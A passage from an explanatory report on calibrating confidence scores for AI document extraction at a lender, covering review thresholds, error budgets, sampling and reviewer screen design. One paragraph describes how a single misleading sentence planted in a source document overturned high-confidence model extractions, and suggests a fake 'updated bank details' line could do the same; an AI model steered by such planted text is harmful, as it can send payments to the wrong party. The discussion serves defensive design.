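Together, the three channels raised the AUROC from 0.54–0.74 to above 0.90 in every test, so the bank's researchers could auto-accept far more fields for the same error target. The near-perfect results come from the synthetic invoices, whose clean, repetitive templates suit the method. Merging the two models' answers added little, and the merged result was slightly below Gemini's alone on the advertising orders.

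Layout measurements accounted for 49% of the influence on the classifier, perception measurements for 39% and validation measurements for the rest. The most influential single measurement was the number of similar past documents, so the score depends heavily on whether the system has processed a layout before. Breaking the classifier's output down by measurement also shows a reviewer why a field scored low, for example because the two models disagreed.

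### Two readings by one model: ExtractConf

Kumar's system, ExtractConf, has the same model read each document twice. The first reading fills a slot for every field and is more prone to inventing values. The second lists whatever values the model finds on the page, so it tends to miss inconspicuous ones. If the first reading gives a due date for the timber invoice and the second finds none, the model may have invented the date. The system also compares where on the page the two readings found each value. It then feeds 40 measurements to a classifier similar to OCBC's.

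On real invoices, ExtractConf reached an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.705 for average token probability. Classifiers that Kumar trained on only one kind of evidence reached 0.896 for text recognition, 0.828 for agreement between the readings and 0.814 for position. Kumar concludes that the condition of the document predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty does.

The test set had only 267 fields, about 196 correct and 71 wrong. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.90 to 0.96 for ExtractConf's AUROC and 0.64 to 0.77 for token probability's. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because fields from the same document tend to go wrong together, but the improvement is too large to be chance. The test set is too small to establish the finer differences, such as the drop in AUROC from 0.928 to 0.911 when the second reading was removed, or the gap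 between text recognition (0.896) and the token statistics (0.880).

Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy in the top confidence band, and says this band covers 80% of the fields. These figures can't both be right. A band that size would hold 214 of the 267 fields, and only about 196 fields in the whole set were correct, so its accuracy could not exceed 92%. An accuracy of 99.1% would fit one error in about 110 fields, but with a sample that small, the true error rate in the band could plausibly be as high as 5%. At that rate, every 100,000 fields the lender auto-accepted would contain 5,000 errors rather than 900.

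### Would these scores work on the lender's documents?

Both studies used public documents, mainly invoices, and neither tested payslips or bank statements. Their models also made far more errors than the lender's system does, partly because the OCBC study used strict scoring that counts a company name with one extra word as wrong. Errors like that may be easier to detect than the 3% that remain in a well-tuned system, so the lender's AUROC could be lower.

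The OCBC scoring is too lenient for dates. It ignores the order of day and month, so it treats 3 April and 4 March as the same date. It also accepts a date with the wrong month if the day and year are right. A classifier trained on labels from this scoring would learn to give high confidence scores to errors that matter in a date of birth. The lender would need a stricter rule before using the method on identity documents.

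Unfamiliar layouts are a greater concern. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained a confidence score on invoices and other business documents, partly using the internal states of a small open model. Its AUROC was 0.94 on documents similar to those in its training data, but 0.61 and 0.78 on two kinds of form that were not in that data. On one of these, a notice of large shareholdings, only 82% of the values that scored 0.90 or more were correct, compared with 77% of all values on the form. Kumar's score performed better when moved from invoices to receipts, with an AUROC of 0.858.

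Jin and colleagues argue that new layouts are rare in banking and that each one becomes familiar after a few documents. That is plausible for invoices from regular suppliers, but less convincing for a mortgage lender, whose applicants may work for thousands of small employers.

OCBC's choice of models and settings probably made stated confidence look worse than it needs to be. OCBC switched off reasoning in both models, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, later scored worst of the 15 models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). That study asked the models 200 general multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Flash-Lite scored 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored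 0.103, about the same as a human tester.

There is also some evidence from tasks closer to document extraction:

- In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 on questions about tables. It was the only one of five models to do much better than chance.
- In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a study of insurance claims, values with confidence above 0.85 agreed with expert assessments more than 95% of the time. Agreement was about 85% for scores between 0.70 and 0.85.

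The lender should therefore test its own model's stated confidence before building anything more elaborate, and repeat the test for each model it considers, because accuracy varies widely too. On the BNY cheques, GPT-5.1 read both amounts correctly 49% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 84% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 96%.

Even a good ranking doesn't protect against misleading text in the document. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, extracted facts from cyber-security reports using two low-cost models, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for comparison. Ranking results by agreement across samples helped identify the more accurate ones. But adding one sentence that attributed something to the wrong party overturned high-confidence results in 96% to 100% of cases. A line on an invoice about "updated bank details" might have a similar effect, which is another reason to have a person review account numbers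 whatever their score.

### Testing and repairing calibration

To test calibration, the lender takes a random sample of scored fields, including ones it would normally auto-accept. Staff check them by blind re-keying, which means typing each value without seeing the extracted one. The lender then groups the results by field, document type and score. These are invented results for three combinations:

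| Field and document | Original score | Fields checked | Average score | Share correct | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payslips | 0.95 or more | 400 | 0.98 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Income, payslips | 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.90 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Income, tax returns | 0.95 or more | 400 | 0.98 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Income, tax returns | 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.90 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Account number, invoices | 0.95 or more | 400 | 0.98 | 99.5% | 0.995 |
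| Account number, invoices | 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.90 | 94% | 0.94 |

If nine in ten high-scoring incomes came from payslips, a test that combined both document types would find about 96% of the incomes correct, close to the average score of 0.98. The lender would have to test each document type separately to see that 10% of the high-scoring incomes from tax returns are wrong, five times the error rate implied by the score.

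Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of fields. For payslip incomes it is (400 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05) ÷ 600, or 0.023. It is also 0.023 for account numbers, but those scores are too low, which only makes reviewers check more than they need to, while the payslip scores are too high, which lets errors through. The lender should therefore look at the direction of each gap as well as the average.

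Recalibration replaces each score with the share of fields in its band that were correct, as in the last column. With narrower bands, random variation can make a higher band look less accurate than the one below it. A method called isotonic regression merges such bands. If 88% of fields scored 0.80 to 0.85 were correct but only 84% of those scored 0.85 to 0.90, and both bands had the same number of fields, all of those fields would get a new score of 0.86.

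Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of Kumar's system from 0.199 to 0.034 and left its AUROC almost unchanged. It can't fix a score that ranks fields badly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032, but the AUROC was only 0.53–0.60. But recalibrating each document type separately can improve the overall ranking. In the table, high-scoring incomes from tax returns ranked level with those from payslips before recalibration and rank below them afterwards.

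Sample size limits how finely the lender can adjust its scores. With 388 of 400 payslip incomes correct, the true rate could be between about 95% and 98%, so the one-point gap may be chance, but the eight-point gap on tax returns is not. The lender should also test the new scores on documents it did not use to calculate them, and keep all the fields from one document together in either the calculation group or the test group.

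A new document type needs its own labelled sample. Harikrishnan and colleagues found that about 120 labelled fields recovered much of the performance lost on unfamiliar forms, raising one AUROC from 0.64 to 0.91 and another from 0.68 to 0.83. The score they tested predicts whether the software has found the right place on the page, not whether the value is correct. Even if a lender checked 120 fields and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 2.5%.

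The labels must also be right. Goh and Mueller found major mistakes in the reference answers of existing public datasets. Jin and colleagues suggest that banks train their classifiers on documents that staff have already approved, which would provide plenty of labels at little cost. But past approvals include errors that reviewers missed, and a classifier trained on them would learn to give similar errors high scores. For account numbers and incomes, it is worth having two people re-key the sample separately and settle any differences by checking the page. The lender should repeat the whole test before it changes the extraction model or its instructions, and at intervals after launch as its documents change.

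## Setting the review threshold

With calibrated scores, the lender can replace its placeholder thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95. It can compare the cost of a review with the loss the review would probably prevent, or decide what share of auto-accepted fields may be wrong and look for a threshold that stays within that limit. Either way, it needs enough reviewers to handle the fields that fall below the threshold.

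### Weighing a review against an error

If a lender auto-accepts a field that has probability p of being correct, the chance of an error is 1 − p. If an error costs L on average, the expected loss is (1 − p)L.

A review costs c, and reviewers miss a share m of the errors in front of them. An error therefore survives the review with probability m(1 − p), and the expected cost of reviewing is c + m(1 − p)L. Auto-accepting is cheaper if

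(1 − p)L < c + m(1 − p)L

Subtracting m(1 − p)L from both sides leaves (1 − p)(1 − m)L < c. The left side is now the average loss that a review would prevent, so a review is worth paying for only if it costs less than that. Dividing by (1 − m)L gives the rule. Auto-accept if

1 − p < c / (L(1 − m))

Suppose a review costs £0.30, which covers opening the document, the 20 seconds of checking and supervision. Suppose also that reviewers miss 20% of errors, though the real figure depends on how the lender designs the task. If the lender sends payment cards to an address, an error might cost £30. The limit is then 0.30 / (30 × 0.8), or 0.0125, so the lender should auto-accept the address only if p is above 0.9875. For an account number, where an error costs £3,000, the limit is 0.000125, or one error in 8,000, so p must be above 0.999875.

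No confidence score can realistically meet that limit. Even the 99.1% accuracy that Kumar reported for the top confidence band would mean about 70 times as many errors as the limit allows. Every account number therefore needs either human review or an independent check, such as the match with a confirmed supplier account. If 1% of readings are wrong and one in 100 of those passes the match, about one in 10,000 of the numbers that pass is wrong, which is just within the limit.

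The idea behind the rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) attributes to Chow a version in which a system should decline to answer when its expected loss exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. The lender's rule adds m because the person who takes over can also be wrong.

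The rule can also be used in reverse to calculate the loss per error that a given threshold implies. At the lender's costs, a threshold of 0.90 implies that an error costs £3.75, 0.95 implies £7.50 and 0.99 implies £37.50. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises that financial decisions made using its document reader "might require thresholds of 90% or higher". In a worked example, AWS sets 99% for a mailing address and 90% for every other field. A 99% threshold would be about right for the lender's payment cards, but 90% would suit a financial decision only if a mistake cost less than £4.

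The lender's own placeholder thresholds were also too low. For a routine letter, which costs £2 to send again, the threshold should be about 0.81 instead of 0.70. For the medium class, where an error costs £100, it should be 0.996 instead of 0.95.

For some fields, the loss varies from one document to the next. If an error in the account number would lose the lender the whole invoice amount, the number needs a p of 0.9925 on a £50 invoice, but on a £50,000 invoice the chance of error must be below one in 130,000. Software can calculate the threshold from the invoice total, but if it misreads £48,000 as £4,800, it will set the threshold too low, so the total should first pass its own checks.

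Two features of the rule are easy to misuse:

- **Poor reviewers lower the threshold.** If they miss half the errors instead of 20%, the address threshold falls from 0.9875 to 0.98, because each review prevents less harm. The lender should improve the review before it accepts that answer.
- **The rule assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct value.** If they wrongly change one correct account number in 5,000, the threshold for account numbers falls from 0.999875 to about 0.9996. Above that point, the harm from reviewers' own mistakes and the cost of their time outweigh the errors they catch.

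### Setting an error budget instead

Some errors, such as refusing a mortgage to someone who could afford it, are hard to price. Franc and colleagues note that an error and a rejection may not have costs in the same units. The lender can avoid the problem by setting an error budget, a maximum auto-accepted error rate, and auto-accepting as many fields as that allows. Or it can fix the number of fields its staff can review and minimise the errors among the rest.

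Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to accept a field if its expected loss is below some threshold and reject it if the loss is above. The approaches differ in where they set that threshold and in what kind of scores the lender needs. The cost rule needs accurate probabilities, but the other two can work with any score that ranks the fields correctly by risk.

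A budget limits the average error rate, so it can let through fields with error rates far above that limit. Suppose the lender auto-accepts 400,000 fields with a 0.5% error rate and 32,000 with a 7% error rate. That makes 4,240 errors among 432,000 fields, which meets a 1% budget. But if each error costs £30, reviewing one of the riskier fields for £0.30 would prevent an average loss of £1.68. The lender should therefore set separate budgets for fields with different consequences, and use the cost rule wherever it can estimate the loss.

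### Testing a threshold against the budget

Chow showed that if a system uses an optimum rejection rule, its error rate can be calculated from its rejection rates. This works only if the system's probabilities are correct. The lender's probabilities are estimates, so the lender needs to test its system on labelled data.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure for this, known as Learn-Then-Test. For the lender, one version would work as follows:

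1. Choose a budget, such as 1%, and an acceptable chance of breaking it, such as 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the data.
3. Re-key a random sample of fields blind, and count the errors among those that score at or above each threshold.
4. For the strictest threshold, calculate how likely it would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were 1%. If the probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes.
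5. Move to the next threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

With invented results, the test might look like this:

| Threshold | Fields at or above it | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 3 | 1% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 1,300 | 6 | 3% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 1,500 | 9 | 7% | Fail |

The lender would use a threshold of 0.98. At 0.97, only 0.6% of the sampled fields were wrong, but the sample is too small to rule out a true error rate above 1%. The order of testing also matters, because if the lender tried every threshold and chose the one with the best result, each attempt would be another chance to pass by luck, and the lender would need a stricter test to compensate.

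The procedure guarantees that if the lender repeated the whole exercise many times with new samples, at most 5% of the chosen thresholds would break the budget. In one test on images, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of failure, and one version of the procedure did break its limits in 10% of random trials. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a poor score leads to fewer auto-accepted fields or to no passing threshold.

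The calculation does not cover each type of document separately, so the lender's tax returns need their own test. It also assumes that errors are independent, and the simplest way to ensure this is to sample one field per document.

The guarantee also holds only if future documents resemble the sample. Suppose the lender has certified a 1% error rate, and then a large employer redesigns its payslip. If 5% of next month's auto-accepted fields come from the new layout and 15% of those are wrong, the overall error rate rises to 1.7%. The certified rate no longer holds, but the procedure has no way to detect this. A new camera app or a new version of the extraction model could have the same effect. This is a realistic danger, since the confidence score that Harikrishnan and colleagues tested became much less reliable on unfamiliar forms.

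### How many fields to label

The sample needed to show that the error rate is below a given limit is smallest when it contains no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing n correct fields in a row would be 0.99^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 error-free fields show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The lender needs 2,995 error-free fields for a limit of 0.1%, and about 24,000 for the account number's limit of one in 8,000. At 30 seconds a field, re-keying those 24,000 fields alone would take 200 hours.

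These minimums assume that the sample contains no errors. With one error, the lender needs 473 fields to show that the rate is below 1%. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a 299-field test, which allows no errors. The lender should plan for a larger sample than the minimum.

Testing 12 fields separately on each of five document types would also require the lender to check 60 samples of at least 299, or about 18,000 fields in total. If all 60 groups were slightly over budget, about three would still pass by chance. It makes sense to test the most consequential fields separately and group the others.

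### Coverage at 5% and 10% error

Jin and colleagues used Learn-Then-Test to set thresholds for their confidence scores. The table gives the percentage of fields they could auto-accept at two error targets, with Qwen first and Gemini second.

| | Real invoices, 5% | Real invoices, 10% | Synthetic invoices, 5% | Synthetic invoices, 10% | Advertising orders, 5% | Advertising orders, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
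| Agreement across five readings | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Stated confidence | 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 1.5 / 0.1 | 2.9 / 0.1 |
| Three channels combined | 20.7 / 21.4 | 39.3 / 42.6 | 62.4 / 66.6 | 66.3 / 70.5 | 25.7 / 35.9 | 60.5 / 66.9 |
| Both models' answers merged | 28.1 | 49.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 | 41.3 | 70.8 |

The models' own signals were almost useless for deciding which fields to auto-accept. On real invoices, stated confidence let the researchers auto-accept at most 0.3% of fields at the 5% target, compared with about 21% for the combined score. Merging the two models' answers barely changed the AUROC, but it raised the share of fields auto-accepted on real invoices to 28%. When the models disagreed, the system kept the answer with the higher score, so more of its answers were correct.

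Coverage also depends on extraction accuracy. Gemini extracted 63.9% of the fields on synthetic invoices correctly, so even a perfect confidence score could have auto-accepted only about 67% of the fields at the 5% error target. The combined score came very close, at 66.6%, but left much more room for improvement on real invoices.

A 5% error target is far too loose for payments. If 5% of account numbers were wrong and each error cost £3,000, auto-accepting a number would save a £0.30 review but lose £150 on average. In credit, the lender would assess one applicant in 20 on the wrong income. This lender already extracts 97% of fields correctly, so it could meet the target without reviewing anything. Error rates of 5% or 10% are suitable for archives and search indexes, where a mistake costs a few pounds at most.

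The method allows a stricter target, and Jin and colleagues call even one wrongly approved amount or account number a critical error. But their datasets are too small to certify a very low rate. The largest contains about 5,100 fields, of which each model read about 2,700 correctly. Even a score that selected every correct value and no wrong ones would select fewer than the 2,995 values that a 0.1% limit requires.

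### The lender's monthly queue

Matches with confirmed supplier accounts and bank statements have moved most of the lender's 80,000 high-class fields down a class. Reviewers get the remaining high-class fields and any others that fail a hard check or score below the threshold for their class. Together these are 10% of all fields, or 48,000 a month.

Suppose the fields sent for review contain 70% of the errors. The queue then holds 10,080 of the 14,400 wrong fields, and about one field in five in it is wrong. The other 4,320 are among the 432,000 auto-accepted fields, which therefore have an error rate of 1.0%. If reviewers miss 20% of the errors in the queue, another 2,016 remain. The total is then 6,336 errors, a residual error rate of 1.3% across all fields.

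At £0.30 each, the reviews cost £14,400 a month, or £1.79 for each error caught. If the lender extended the queue, each additional error would cost more to catch. If the next 48,000 fields contained 15% of the errors, catching each one would cost £8.33. If the 48,000 after that contained 5%, it would cost £25. The lender should still review both groups if a missed error costs £30, but neither if it costs £2.

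A 1% error rate among auto-accepted fields compounds across a document. If errors are independent, all 12 fields are correct in 0.99^12, or about 89%, of documents. About one document in nine would contain a mistake, or somewhat fewer if errors cluster. To get 99% of documents entirely right, the lender would need an error rate of about one field in 1,200.

Coverage compounds in the same way. The lender auto-accepts 90% of its fields, but if the reviewed fields were spread randomly, only 0.9^12, or 28%, of documents would get straight-through processing. If the reviewed fields were all in the same documents, the figure would be 90%. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure should therefore say whether it refers to fields or documents.

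### When there are too few reviewers

At 20 seconds each, 48,000 reviews take 267 hours a month, nearly two people's full-time work. If the lender has only one reviewer, it has to choose which fields to leave unreviewed. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a fixed limit on rejections for cases like this, where the bottleneck is how fast people can review them.

The lender should rank fields by the loss that a review would prevent, (1 − p)(1 − m)L, divided by the time the review takes, rather than simply reviewing the lowest scores first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking by "review value", which also considers how easily a reviewer could correct the error. They used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed only 20% to be reviewed.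 Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both caught about 40% of the wrong answers, the maximum possible. But ranking by review value selected about 102 errors that were straightforward to correct, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone.

However, when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, they found that the review-value ranking left 12 percentage points more of the weighted total unreviewed, because some of the worst errors were the hardest to correct. A lender that copied this ranking might put an illegible payslip at the back of the queue. Even if a reviewer can't work out the right income, they can stop the application and ask for a new document, so the lender should count that as fixing the error.

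"Learning to defer" methods predict whether a particular person would do better than the model on a particular case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão et al., 2024) applies this to fraud detection. Its system combines a fraud classifier, a model of each analyst's likely errors, and an optimiser that assigns cases within each analyst's workload limit. It needs only one analyst's decision for each past case, which makes it more practical than methods that require every analyst to judge every case.

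The system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. However, the bank account applications were synthetic and the nine analysts were simulated, so real staff might be less predictable. The researchers also gave the classifier and each analyst roughly equal shares of the cases, which a lender is unlikely to do.

Alves and colleagues trained the model and the deferral rule separately, which would suit the lender well. Some methods train the two together, so the model can fail to learn how to decide the cases that usually go to people. Alves and colleagues avoided this because such a model would do badly whenever staff were absent and it had to decide those cases itself.

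A large queue may also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as changing with the work a person has already done. In the cost rule, m would then rise over a long shift, and adding a field to the queue could make the reviews of other fields worse.

### Lowering the threshold to clear a backlog

The quickest way to shorten a growing review queue is to lower the review threshold so that fewer fields fall below it. (In money-laundering checks, where a high score means suspicion, the equivalent is to raise the alert threshold.) Software suppliers present thresholds partly as a way to manage workload. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes them as filters "to limit the number of documents" that people review and lists cost control among their benefits.

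Adjusting the threshold to the backlog is defensible. In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a system that sends uncertain answers to a queue of experts, and proved that the best threshold depends on the length of the queue, because each new item can delay others. In the cost rule, this amounts to adding the cost of delay to c. If a backlog adds £0.60 per review, c rises to £0.90 and the address threshold falls from 0.9875 to 0.9625. The account number threshold falls only to 0.999625, which is still higher than any realistic score. A backlog can therefore justify fewer reviews of addresses but not of account numbers.

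The model also assumes that the system must accept an answer when the queue is full. The lender could instead hold the payment until a reviewer is free. A late payment may annoy the merchant, but it is much easier to fix than a payment to the wrong person.

Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If early results make a confidence level look safer than it is, the system stops sending those answers for review and gets no further evidence to correct the mistake. They therefore assume the worst plausible accuracy for each confidence level until there is enough evidence. The lender can avoid this problem by continuing to check a random sample of auto-accepted fields.

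Staffing can end up determining the review threshold, as it did at U.S. Bank. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, reported in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank capped the number of alerts from its money-laundering software from at least 2009 until 2014. As late as 2012, the bank had only 30 investigators for over $340 billion in assets. An employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

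The bank had evidence that the caps were too tight. Its staff regularly sampled transactions that had fallen just short of triggering an alert. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank stopped the sampling in April 2012. When it later reviewed part of the period, it found over $318 million in suspicious activity that it had failed to report because it had suppressed alerts, and it filed 1,528 late reports.

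FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty, which also covered other failings, such as not monitoring some currency transfers. Banking Dive reports that the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, had to pay $450,000 personally. According to FinCEN, subordinates and regulators had warned that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised".

The lender could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it lowers its thresholds to release 12,000 fields from the queue, and 8% of them are wrong. The auto-accepted error rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%, which might look acceptable on a monthly report. But the lender saves £3,600 by skipping reviews that would have caught 768 errors and, at £30 an error, prevented about £23,000 in losses.

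The lender can check whether the threshold is too low by sampling fields just above it, as U.S. Bank's staff did with alerts, and comparing their error rate with the cost rule. If more than 1.25% of addresses in that sample are wrong, the threshold is too low. The lender can clear a backlog safely by paying for overtime, asking customers to retake blurred photographs, or temporarily auto-accepting more fields in the low class. Any reduction in the threshold should have an end date and the approval of someone who isn't responsible for the size of the queue. The lender should also repeat the Learn-Then-Test procedure if the new threshold is lower than the ones that passed.

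## Designing the reviewer's task

The lender's cost rule assumes that reviewers miss 20% of the errors in the data they review. This is plausible, since *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. But the share they miss depends heavily on the kind of error and how the lender sets up the task.

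*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the lender's situation. In it, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a value "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and 77% of values from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of values that broke a rule, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

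If half the errors in the lender's queue were misread digits, 30% were values taken from the wrong place and 20% came from misunderstood rules, reviewers with the same catch rates would find about 70% of the errors instead of 80%.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may affect trained staff less than people recruited online. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

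### Should the reviewer see the extracted value?

The lender can have reviewers check the extracted value against the page. Or, as in its calibration tests, it can have them type the value from the page without seeing the extracted one, and have software compare the two.

The best evidence on re-keying comes from research on double data entry, where someone enters the data a second time and software checks for mismatches. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to different methods of entering data from paper forms. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check at all. Later experiments found a smaller gap, perhaps because participants were looking for planted errors instead of their own. In Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015), *Double Entry*, 101 students checked 20 sheets each.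 Those who checked by eye left 2.4 times as many errors as those who re-entered the data, but re-entry took 45% longer. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, with 412 students, also found double entry substantially more accurate.

The lender can use Maxim and colleagues' figures to estimate the benefit and cost of re-keying. If reviewers miss 20% of errors when they confirm values, they would miss about 8% when they re-key them. Each review would take 29 seconds instead of 20, so its cost would rise from £0.30 to about £0.44, which adds £1,350 per 10,000 fields.

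| Per 10,000 fields | High-scoring fields, 1% wrong | Fields in the current queue, 21% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 100 | 2,100 |
| Extra errors caught by re-keying | About 12 | About 245 |
| Extra cost per additional error caught | About £116 | About £5.50 |

Under the lender's matrix, a person confirms high-class fields that score 0.95 or more. At these costs, the person should re-key them instead, because an error in that class typically costs well over £116. An address used for payment cards, where an error costs £30, is worth re-keying only when its score is low, and an address used for routine letters is never worth re-keying.

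Experiments with prefilled tax returns also suggest that a visible value helps only when it is right. In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, people reported their taxes most accurately on correctly prefilled forms, less accurately on blank ones and least accurately on wrongly prefilled ones. Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, tested real taxpayers and concluded that prefilling is worthwhile only with highly reliable information, whereas the values in the lender's review queue are its least reliable.

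However, taxpayers, unlike reviewers, can gain from leaving some errors uncorrected. *Behavioural Impact of Pre-populating Self-assessment Forms* reports that many participants responded to wrong pre-filled values by evading more tax. Only a small group seemed to accept the pre-filled value to save effort, and that group is the better guide to how reviewers behave.

The best evidence for showing reviewers the extracted value comes from medical research. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared people verifying values extracted by Anthropic's Claude with people doing all the work, during six reviews of published studies. Across 9,341 items, the assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%, with major errors in 2.5% and 2.7% of items respectively. The assisted method also saved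 a median of 41 minutes per study, even with versions of Claude that are now old.

Much of that saving probably came from not having to search long papers for each number. Finding an account number on a one-page invoice takes seconds, so the lender would save less. The trial also did not test blind re-keying against an AI's output. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues) proposes a very similar method, in which one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person reconciles the results. In the paper's test, 4% of the data that the AI tools extracted was invented.

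### What to put on the screen

The simplest review screen shows an enlarged crop of the page next to the extracted value. This helps reviewers catch misread digits, but not values taken from the wrong place on the page. If the system has mistaken the year-to-date figure for monthly pay, the crop will show that same figure and match the extracted value. The reviewer needs to see the column heading, and preferably the whole payslip.

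A whole page takes longer to search, but highlighting can make up for that. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for court staff in Los Angeles. The staff check whether a debt collector's claim meets the legal requirements before the court rules against someone who hasn't responded. Each case file has about 55 pages. The assistant recommends an answer on each requirement and highlights the supporting passages on the original pages. Its software discards any quotation it can't find there.

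The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt and by 47% on the date of the last payment, both of which required searching the file. Students still accepted some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

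Human review added a little to the assistant's accuracy. Students who used the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, for example 92% against 89% on the debtor's address, but less accurate on the seventh, at 91% against 93%. Differences this small may be due to chance.

Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

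Highlighting is riskier when the reviewer is re-keying an account number. If the invoice shows two IBANs, a single highlight shows the reviewer which one the system chose, so the software should highlight both in the same colour.

The document should also be the only place where the reviewer can find the number. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices and secretly replaced the account number on the second payment. The confirmation page displayed the fraudulent number. A majority of customers did not check the payment at all, and many others checked it against that page instead of the invoice.

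Even people who do check are bad at comparing long strings. *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007) reports that, in a simulated online bank at Queensland University of Technology, attacks that changed one digit of the account number succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 21% for attacks that changed five or more. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) cites eye-tracking evidence that people pay most attention to the start of a string and less towards the end. In a British IBAN, the start is much the same for everyone at the same bank, and the last eight digits are the customer's account number.

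A better layout speeds up comparison but does not make it reliable. In *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (2026), Blanchard, Selker and colleagues had 178 people compare pairs of strings. Placing one string above the other was up to 27% faster than placing them side by side. Superimposing them in two colours was two to three times as fast as keeping them apart. But average error rates were at least 4% in every format and reached 60%. The study addressed situations where nobody can fully trust the machine to make the comparison. The lender can trust its own software to compare two strings, so its reviewers should spend their time reading the page.

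People seem more alert when they type a number themselves. In a small trial in *IntegriScreen* (2020), participants entering payments noticed 51 of 56 attempts to tamper with the details. The only kind of attack that fooled more than one person changed three characters of an IBAN while the participant was copying it.

The lender also has to decide whether to show the confidence score and the reason for the review. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested displaying a score and displaying a message that the AI was withholding its score. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure in scenarios based on real cases. The AI scored each of three possible causes from 0 to 100. The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers' system flagged as potentially harmful, nearly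 all of which were wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 41% |
| Score withheld, with the message "the model defers to you" | 55% | 42% |

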